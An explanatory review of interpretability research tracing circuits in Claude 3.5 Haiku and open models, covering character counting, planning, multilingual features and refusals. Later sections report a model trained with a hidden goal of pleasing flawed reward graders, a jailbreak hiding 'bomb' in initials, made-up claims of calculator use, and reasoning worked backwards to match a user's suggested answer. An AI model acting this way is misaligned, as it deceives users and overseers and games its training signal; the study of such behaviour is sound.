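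Ten features in the early layers track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, and these ranges overlap. The ranges become wider further into the line. On the word "called", for example, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another roughly 45 to 65. The relative strengths of neighbouring features narrow the count down, although no feature stands for a single count such as 42.

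To see what the features represent together, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, for each count from 1 to 150. This gave them 150 points in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points vary most. The first six directions account for 95% of the variance. The points, joined in order of count, form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions.

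The ten features together cover this curve, each representing one stretch of it. Combinations of two or three neighbouring features reproduce the points in between quite closely, with slight kinks near the features themselves. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold, a continuous shape in the model's activity where each position represents a value of some quantity.

The model places the counts on a curve that bends through several dimensions, so all the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions. A linear probe, a formula that researchers fit to read a quantity from a model's activity, accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count, which seems to support a straight line with the count as the distance along it. But neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart on a straight line. Either the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the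 vector for 1, or neighbouring counts would lie so close together that noise would blur them. Normalisation makes the problem worse, because it evens out differences in length.

Because the curve is bent into only six dimensions, the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart, then rises above zero again, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. With 150 dimensions, each count could have a direction similar to its neighbours' and perpendicular to all others. The researchers reproduced ringing by taking an ideal table of similarities for points on a circle and computing its best approximation in five dimensions. They also found it in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels the rest. Ringing is therefore expected whenever a network packs many ordered values into a few dimensions, whatever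 it uses them for.

### Counting the characters

The attention heads of the first two layers do most of the counting. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count four times as much as the MLP layers do.

The heads start from the number of tokens and assume about four characters for each. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the previous newline. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. If the head attends to the newline for s tokens and can later spread its attention over at most r tokens, its output stands for roughly these counts:

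attention on the newline: 4 × s characters

no attention on the newline: 4 × (s + r) characters

For example, with s = 4 and r = 8, these are 16 and 48 characters. The head then adjusts its estimate up or down depending on whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

One such head gives only a coarse estimate, but other heads switch away from the newline at different points, so the sum of their outputs gives a finer one. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, so the curve comes from adding the outputs together. The count is still imprecise after the second layer, where probes have a typical error of about five characters, but the representation becomes sharper in later layers.

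### Detecting the end of the line

The model then compares the count with the line width, which it represents on a separate curve at the newline tokens. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads make this comparison by rotating one curve relative to the other.

A circle shows why this works. Suppose the count i lies at the angle iθ and the width k at the angle kθ, where θ is a small fixed angle. The dot product of two such vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them:

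cos((k − i)θ)

It is largest when the count equals the width, by which time the line is already full. If the head first rotates the count forward by d steps, the dot product becomes

cos((k − i − d)θ)

and is largest when d characters remain. The head's attention to the newline rises with this value, so strong attention signals that the end of the line is near. The same rotation works for every width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, a head could only multiply the two, and the product i × k has no peak where the numbers are close.

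The real curves are more complicated than circles, but the head's weights have the predicted effect. Before the head transforms them, the similarity between the directions for count and width peaks at about 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, when the count equals the width. Afterwards, it peaks at almost 1, when the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer produces almost no pattern.

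The model uses sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different rotation, because a single head's output is similar at 5 and at 17 remaining characters. Together, their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues had predicted the additional heads after finding the first, because a single head cannot add much curvature. Standard attribution graphs leave out the comparison inside a boundary head, so they found it by breaking down the head's attention scores into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues did for the French antonym prompt. The most important pair combined a feature for a count of 35 to 50 characters with one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

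The study does not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. The model might use the longest width, or an average that favours the most recent lines.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

The most influential feature in the aluminum graph is active when the next word would exceed the limit. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two largest inputs are a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching end of the line. Other features are active when the next word just fits, and they make a newline less likely.

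Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions. If one is plotted against the other, a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to the averages and tested it on real text. When they compared a position where the line should break with one where it should not, the boundary ranked the pair correctly 91% of the time.

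The researchers did not work out how the model handles words made of several tokens, or cases where several plausible next words have different lengths. An ideal predictor would move the probability of every word too long for the line to the newline. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not seem to do this, because its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from those for the same text without newlines.

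### Removing the count, changing it and disrupting it

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the directions that represent the character count in one early layer. This greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a newline, but had little effect on other tokens. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The result shows that the model needs the character-count directions to predict line breaks.

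The next experiment tested whether these directions hold a count. On the word "called", where the count is 42, the researchers replaced the average activity for 42 with the average for another count c:

new activity = old activity − μ(42) + μ(c)

μ(c) is the average over all tokens in the dataset with count c. The researchers did this in three adjacent early layers and shifted the count on the preceding word to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. In a similar experiment, they controlled the newline prediction by changing the two-dimensional representation of the characters remaining. These results are more convincing than many of the interventions on capitals and unfamiliar names, which needed several times the normal activation, because here the researchers inserted values that occur in ordinary text.

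Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the counting by changing only the prompt. They had found that in other kinds of text, some counting heads attend to the string "@@" instead of the previous newline. This string is a delimiter in git diffs, which record changes to code, and it can make sense to start counting after it there. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as the previous newline, and the model no longer reliably predicted the next one.

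As a control, the researchers tested 180 two-character strings in the same place. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 79%, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few strings, including ">>", "}}" and "||", had a much larger effect, and most of these also come from code. Strings that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

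Gurnee and colleagues compare these strings to visual illusions. A further experiment weakens the alternative explanation that a piece of code makes the model expect a different kind of document, with different line breaks. When the prompt asked directly which of two texts was shorter, "@@" also changed the answer. But if the part after "@@" was longer than the other text, the model chose the other text as shorter, as expected if it counts from "@@".

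### Separate features or one curve

The ten features and the curve describe the same activity, but the curve is simpler. Geometrically, the comparison inside a boundary head is a rotation, while describing it with features requires a table of connections between every count feature and every width feature. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". A feature graph can be accurate and still split one continuous quantity into so many parts that the mechanism looks more complicated than it is.

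The geometric description also has a drawback, because it required knowing the relevant quantity in advance. To draw the curve, the researchers had to average over tokens with the same number of characters since the last newline. Most concepts have no comparable scale. For the choice of "aluminum" as the next word, the researchers relied on features alone.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried using probes and interventions without the graph, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They had not expected the width to be present only on newline tokens, and they had looked for the count along a single straight direction. From the features, they learned which quantities to look for and where, but it was not obvious what each feature represented. Dozens seemed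 vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers understood the differences only after measuring the features on their artificially wrapped text.

The number of pieces might also be arbitrary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a simple circle to show that a sparse autoencoder can slightly lower its training loss by tiling the circle with more and more features, which may leave fewer for rarer concepts. Gurnee and colleagues did not see this with character counts, where dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges. Some splitting did occur. Three features cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one is more active on wide lines and another is most active near the end of the line.

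The results were less tidy for other quantities. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and examined curves and surfaces for concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. Reconstructing each curve or surface took many more features than it has dimensions, and the features were partly redundant. This may explain why changing a single feature often has erratic effects, since the change can push the model's activity off the curve instead of along it.

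Bhalla and colleagues tried to find such groups without knowing the quantity in advance. They recorded only whether each feature was active and fitted a model from statistical physics, the Ising model:

P(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

Here sᵢ is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Features that tile the same curve should have strong positive links to their neighbours, which overlap with them, and strong negative links to distant features, which do not. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that the researchers had not been looking for, for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Grouping features by the similarity of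 their directions did not work. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless consider the method based on Jᵢⱼ a workaround, because many features respond to several unrelated things and blur the groups.

### Attempts to reproduce the result

The original study concerns a closed model, but others have looked for the same curve in open-weight models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted the newlines correctly, and how well a linear probe could read the character count at each layer:

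| Model | Newlines correct | Best layer for the probe | Variance in the count explained | Variance of the curve in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 87% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 85% | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 72% | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 74% | 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for the family) | 18 | 49% | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for the family) | 6 | 36% | 79% |

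Most of these models have a smooth, ordered curve like Claude 3.5 Haiku's. GPT-2 is the main exception. Size does not explain this, because even the largest GPT-2 model got only 20% of newlines right. Sinii and Balagansky suggested that the training data matters more, but did not test this by training models on different data.

The probes worked best in later layers than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and three dimensions were usually enough, whereas Claude needed six. The difference in dimensions is hard to interpret because Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many. Sinii and Balagansky also confirmed that feature labels can mislead, since automatically generated descriptions often missed a role in counting that was clear when they plotted activation against the count.

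The table also shows that a model can break lines incorrectly even when a probe can read the count from it. The probe did about equally well on the two Pythia models, but the larger one got far more newlines right. Sinii and Balagansky made no interventions, so their results do not show that these models use the curve.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix-like curve in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 96.8% of its variance in three dimensions. When they removed these dimensions, the model's average error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. But when they removed three other directions, in which their probes read the count as a helix, the error hardly changed at widths up to 150. Evidently, the model does not always depend on the directions from which researchers can read a quantity.

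Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring its activity closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. Across widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. This supports the idea that the count matters, but it is weaker evidence about the curve's shape, because training towards an evenly spaced straight line lowered the error almost as much, to 8.4. When they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the model's activity.

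The helix may partly reflect the range of counts researchers chose to measure. In Sinii and Balagansky's T-Tech data, it makes one full turn in about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, close to the 150-character width of the test lines. Todd and colleagues found the same period in Llama. When they included counts up to 300, the helix did not begin a second turn, and the share of variance it captured fell from 69% to 18%.

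A related mechanism appears in tasks that don't involve line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 track how close the sentence is to its target length. Like boundary heads, each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end.

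Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same heads when it has to infer the length. If a prompt contains several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length at the delimiter that closes each string, much as it stores the line width at the newline. The researchers took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activity at these delimiters with activity from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually ended the next string at close to the shorter length.

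Inside these heads, the current position and the target length lie on two curves that line up where the values match, and the similarities show ringing. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen conclude that the two models share a mechanism. The ringing is weak evidence for this because it would appear in any compact representation of an ordered quantity. The alignment of the curves and the delimiter experiment are better evidence.

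To find other uses of these heads, the researchers searched ordinary text and conversations for places where the heads' output resembled its pattern near the end of a sentence. They found such places near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and in haiku. They picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so it is still unclear how much the heads contribute there.

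## Comparisons across models and stages of training

Several open-weight models represent character counts on a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although different companies trained them on different text. A mechanism that recurs across models probably reflects something they have in common, such as their architecture or the structure of ordinary text. When a mechanism does not recur, the differences between the models may show what it depends on. The most informative comparisons change one condition at a time, but large models are so expensive to train that most studies have to use existing ones.

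### Shared features in a larger and a smaller model

The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features in English, French and Chinese. To find out how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they then calculated

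overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in at least one version)

If 300 features are active in the English version, 300 in the French version and 200 in both, then 400 are active in at least one, and the overlap is 200/400, or 0.5. Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline.

The overlap in features between English, French and Chinese was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, especially between Chinese and either of the other languages. English and French share an alphabet and many spellings, which could account for some of their common features. Chinese shares neither with them, so the result for Chinese is better evidence that the larger model represents more of the meaning in a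 form common to the three languages.

With only two models, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences in how Anthropic trained them. Each model also needs its own transcoder. If one transcoder has a single feature for a concept and the other has separate English and Chinese features, the measured overlap will differ even if the models work alike. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard their estimates of how far mechanisms generalise as lower bounds.

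### Planning one word ahead

Claude 3.5 Haiku can prepare a rhyme such as "rabbit" before it starts the line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They required that a representation of a word cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and also affect the choice of words leading up to it (backward planning). Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and use it two words later. But this would not count as backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital.

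Their simplest tasks require a short word that depends on the word after it:

| Prompt | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but "a" is also the more common article. The two smallest models never chose "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model chose it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In the task about the dogs, they wrote "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

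In the largest model's graph for the first prompt, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen used an automatic rule to find such planning features in other examples. Setting these features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" in examples it had gotten right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in examples it had gotten wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a". Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

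Most of the effect of the "accountant" planning features must pass through other features. A simpler explanation would be that they point in nearly the same direction as the output "an" and so promote it directly, but boosting them had a much smaller effect when all other features were held fixed than when those features could change. The model might also store "an accountant" as a single phrase, though that explanation is implausible for "is 1 dog".

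Boosting the planning features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. When these models wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they chose correctly. These models seem to have the mechanism but often fail to activate it.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines and had each model write a second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it seems to rhyme differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It starts the second line with little planning. Near the end, features for the approaching line ending cause attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

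To test for backward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they did not prepare for it. The model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the changed wording, as long as that rhyme was still boosted. In a small minority of couplets, however, features for a particular word were active shortly before the model wrote that word, and some of these features could make a model set up a phrase such as "in the night".

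Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from models with as few as a billion parameters. They averaged a model's activity at the end of many first lines with a target rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity on a new couplet. In most models, this produced the target rhyme about as reliably as the model normally rhymes. To test whether the earlier words of the second line prepare for the rhyme, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish what remained. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even though nothing in the remaining text marked it as part of a poem.

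The two studies use different standards. Maar and colleagues count any improvement over chance as backward planning, so their test can detect a slight adjustment of the line. In the test on Qwen-3, the boosted features keep pushing towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Small models may therefore adapt their lines a little without building them around a chosen word. In both studies, planning became stronger with model size.

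Maar and colleagues also changed the planned answer to a question, for example from "eye" to "heart", and found that all 23 models shifted from "an" towards "a". I find this less convincing as evidence of planning, because the average activity before an answer about an eye may already contain a preference for "an". Adding that activity would then change the article directly.

The location of the rhyme information differs between models too. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activity at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku has its "rabbit" features. In all three families, the probes' accuracy advantage at the line break over later positions was greatest in the largest model. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap between the line break and the next token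 rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

A probe can't show whether the model uses this information. Ma and Rui therefore replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, although with only five prompt pairs the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect. These models switched rhymes only when the researchers replaced the activity on the last word of the first line.

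In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what they carry along this path changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break.

Size alone does not explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. Maar and colleagues found that changing the line break also had a strong effect in Gemma-2-9B, which suggests that the difference has to do with the Gemma family. But where a model stores the rhyme doesn't show whether it plans, because a model that stores it at the last word can still use it while writing the rest of the line.

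### Changing the languages in the training text

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own small models so that they could control the training text. They used English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the share of English from 20% to 90%. They trained four models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on web text, and another four with 4 layers on translated children's stories. They trained one further model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

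The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σ p(l) log p(l) / log 5, summed over the five languages l

Here p(l) is the share of the feature's active passages that are in language l. A feature active only in German scores 0, one equally active in German and French scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1.

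In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower towards the end. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, and so did Llama-3.2-1B, which Harrasse and colleagues included for comparison. A shared representation therefore does not require English, even if English has a special position in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle layers a fundamental property of the architecture. All their models were transformers that learned several languages, so their experiment supports the narrower claim that the pattern does not depend on any one language being dominant. The 4-layer models lacked the pattern, which may mean that a model needs a certain depth, but these models were also trained on different text.

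The mixture did affect other parts of the mechanism. A few late-layer features are active on more than half of all tokens in one language and help produce words in it. As the share of English rose, the overlap of these language features with the English ones increased from 77% to 84%. Dominant languages had fewer such features, which fits the idea that English is a default output that needs little extra support. Replacing one language's features with another's moved the right word in the new language up the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes.

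They also fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German and continued training the transcoder on the fine-tuned model. The features changed most in the last layers. This suggests that a model improves in a language largely by getting better at converting shared meanings into that language's words. Arabic also poses a problem in the first few layers, because the tokeniser often cuts Arabic words into small fragments that these layers have to put back together.

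### How fine-tuning may produce refusals

Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia but not for cleaning with both, because together they produce a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues traced 200 harmful prompts of various kinds to look for features that many refusals share, and found several dozen that were consistently influential.

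The researchers then examined how such features connect, using global weights, which do not depend on any single prompt. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, are active mostly in ordinary text. They feed into general "harmful request" features, which are active mostly when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. These in turn feed into features for refusing.

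Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a new, general concept of a harmful request.

The connections fit this account, but the absence of refusal features is only weak evidence for it. A transcoder learns features from the activations it is trained on, and ordinary text contains few examples of assistants refusing requests, so it could miss refusal features regardless of which stage of training produced them. A stronger test would compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, using transcoders trained on the same conversations.

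### A model trained to please a flawed grader

Lindsey and colleagues have better evidence that fine-tuning attaches an existing concept to conversations. It comes from a research model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often fine-tune models with a reward model, a separate network that grades answers. Marks and colleagues had their model read invented documents about reward models' odd preferences, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy some of these preferences but not others, and penalised it for mentioning the preferences. The model also became more likely to satisfy preferences it had not been trained to satisfy, so it had evidently learned something more general than the individual behaviours it was trained on.

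The researchers traced this model with a transcoder trained on pretraining text, including the invented documents, but not on any conversations. In that text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the graders' preferences. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in the format of a conversation with an assistant, and the feature was active in all 100. Without the format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the graders' preferences was about poems. Five related features were each active in 19% to 100% of the prompts with the format and in at most 3% without it.

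The transcoder was not trained on any conversations, so it could not have learned a link between them and this feature. The link must come from the model, and Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning most likely created it.

Suppressing the features for the graders' preferences changed the model's habits:

| Habit | Trained directly? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | No | about 48% | about 12% |
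| Advising the user to call the emergency number after a question about law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Reminding the user to vote after the same question | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

In the graph for the soup question, the features for the graders' preferences contribute only weakly to "chocolate". Features for herbs and other cooking topics contribute more strongly. Training apparently strengthened the general tendency to please the grader and also built a direct association between recipes and chocolate.

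This case shows that fine-tuning can cause a concept a model learned from documents to become active in conversations on unrelated subjects, including those where it has no visible effect. Marks and colleagues set out to create a model with a hidden goal, so the case can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has this result.

### Replications outside Anthropic

Other groups have looked for the mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku in open-weight models. Hanna and colleagues did this for the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B, using their circuit-tracer library. They found "Texas" features in the graph, suppressed them and boosted "California" features from a question about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%. The effect was weaker than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "Sacramento" reached 97%, and it needed a tenfold boost instead of a twofold one. But Patel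 and colleagues later found a middle step in nearly all of 100 similar questions, which makes this one of the best-supported findings outside Claude.

Gemma-2-2B also represents language separately from meaning. It continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" with "baloncesto", the Spanish word for basketball, and the graph for this prompt has separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Spanish group, the model continued in English but still wrote about basketball.

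Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reviewed such work in a joint report whose contributors include Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. EleutherAI had written its own library for attribution graphs, and Goodfire had built an internal one and used it to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. According to the report, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs mostly make sense, but they have gaps and parts that nobody can interpret, and in many cases prominent error nodes hide the important circuits. The mechanisms were also often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the models were small and less capable.

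The groups also found that cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs on GPT-2 than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, although the difference was not dramatic. This supports Ameisen and colleagues' choice of cross-layer transcoders for Claude.

These replications are only partly independent. Two of the original Anthropic researchers supervised the development of circuit-tracer, and some of the original group contributed to the joint report. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote separate implementations, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the results. A flaw in the method itself still could, since all the groups use transcoders and freeze the attention patterns.

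Circuit tracing is gradually becoming possible on larger models and with other methods. The library by Hanna and colleagues now works with transcoders for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced public tools for tracing that includes attention.

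### In what sense nobody designed the circuits

Anthropic stresses that its models learn their strategies during training. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also develop without anyone programming them.

Developers did not design the mechanisms, but they did intend some of the behaviour. Anthropic trained its models to admit ignorance and refuse harmful requests, and the circuits for unfamiliar names and harmful requests serve these aims. Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model bad habits.

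Training a model to show a behaviour does not determine which mechanism produces it. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B can both write couplets, but only Gemma relies on the line break to carry information about the rhyme. In the grader-pleasing model, training rewarded both the reminders to vote and the chocolate. The reminders disappeared when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the graders' preferences, but the graph for "chocolate" runs mostly through other features.

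The refusal mechanism can also fail to act when the developers want it to. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. In the graph, separate groups of features each promote some of the letters, and no later feature combines them into the idea of a bomb. The model wrote the word and began to comply before it refused. When the researchers boosted a feature for bomb-making requests on the word itself, the model could refuse immediately, so it had a working refusal mechanism that the disguised request did not trigger.

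The refusal came only at the start of a new sentence. Features for sentence beginnings seem to help produce it, although much of their effect probably passes through attention patterns, which the graph does not explain. Developers would be unlikely to design a refusal mechanism that waits for the end of a sentence.

Developers influence the mechanisms indirectly. The share of English in the training text affected how much other languages' features overlapped with English ones, and Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in the same models without that fine-tuning. Researchers can also target an internal representation directly. Todd and colleagues did this with the helix for character counts, but most of the improvement in line breaking came from changes they had not specified.

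## Comparing what models say with how they got there

Nobody designed these mechanisms, so developers cannot look up how a model reached an answer. They can only ask the model or read the reasoning it writes before answering. Such an explanation is faithful only if it matches the process that produced the answer. Researchers have used circuit tracing to check this in a handful of cases so far.

### Explaining an answer afterwards

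Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the circuit they had traced for this sum combines an estimate of the answer's size with its last digit, and has no step for carrying. They had traced that circuit on a bare sum, and the model might calculate differently in a conversation, so they built another graph for the "95" in the conversation and found the same features.

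The model's account is partly right, since the circuit does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But the account also describes carrying a 1 and adding the tens separately, which the circuit does not do.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe the method taught at school. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal procedure made the right number more likely. Neither process rewards a match between the explanation and the procedure. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily produce a match either, because a person or AI judge grading an explanation can check the arithmetic but not the circuit behind it.

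The model may still have access to the information needed for a better explanation, because while writing it, its attention heads can use activity from earlier positions, including the one where it computed the sum. But ordinary training doesn't teach it to describe that activity.

This example covers only one sum and one wording of the question, so it does not show that the model can never describe its own processes. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a method that justifies the answer, and the school method does justify 95. The graph also leaves out the part of the computation that the transcoder misses, which could include some carrying.

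In one of the medical examples from the same study, by contrast, the model's explanation was faithful about the diagnosis it had used. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asks which one other symptom to check for. The model answers "visual disturbances". The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it are active and contribute to the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the bile disorders that the model also represented as a possible diagnosis. The model named preeclampsia in the rationale it gave after its original answer.

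In a less clear example, the patient was a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model asked about chest pain and explained that this could indicate a life-threatening heart condition. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the danger had influenced the choice of question, because the features for that condition received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt.

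Perhaps the model can report a diagnosis more easily than a method of addition because a diagnosis has an ordinary name. People have no common words for a feature that responds to "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", and the training text presumably contains few descriptions of adding in this way. This explanation is only a guess, since there are so few examples to compare.

### Reasoning written before the answer

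Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation given after the answer, this text can be part of the computation, because the model uses the steps it has already written as input when it produces the next one. Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether the written steps matched the internal ones.

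In the first case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it did so by computing the square root of 64, so its written reasoning was faithful.

The other two problems required cos(23423), which the model cannot calculate directly. In one of them, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which was false because it had no access to one. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, and the model seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true.

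The researchers can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. The model's guess might also draw on statistical knowledge, since cosines of random angles tend to be close to 1 or −1. About 29% fall within 0.1 of these extremes, although such values make up only 10% of the range.

In the last case, the task was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which leads to 4. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees. In the graph, features for the suggested "4" and for the multiplication by 5 activate features for 4 / 5 = 0.8, and these promote the digit 8. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to the cosine, although its written reasoning runs the other way. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly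 Take Reasoning Steps*, an article about the study, the model's answers to both cosine problems were wrong.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing "say 8" or the features for 4 / 5 = 0.8 made answers beginning with 8 less likely. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the answer away from 0.8. These changes are good evidence that the model was not calculating a cosine, because that calculation would not require dividing by 5.

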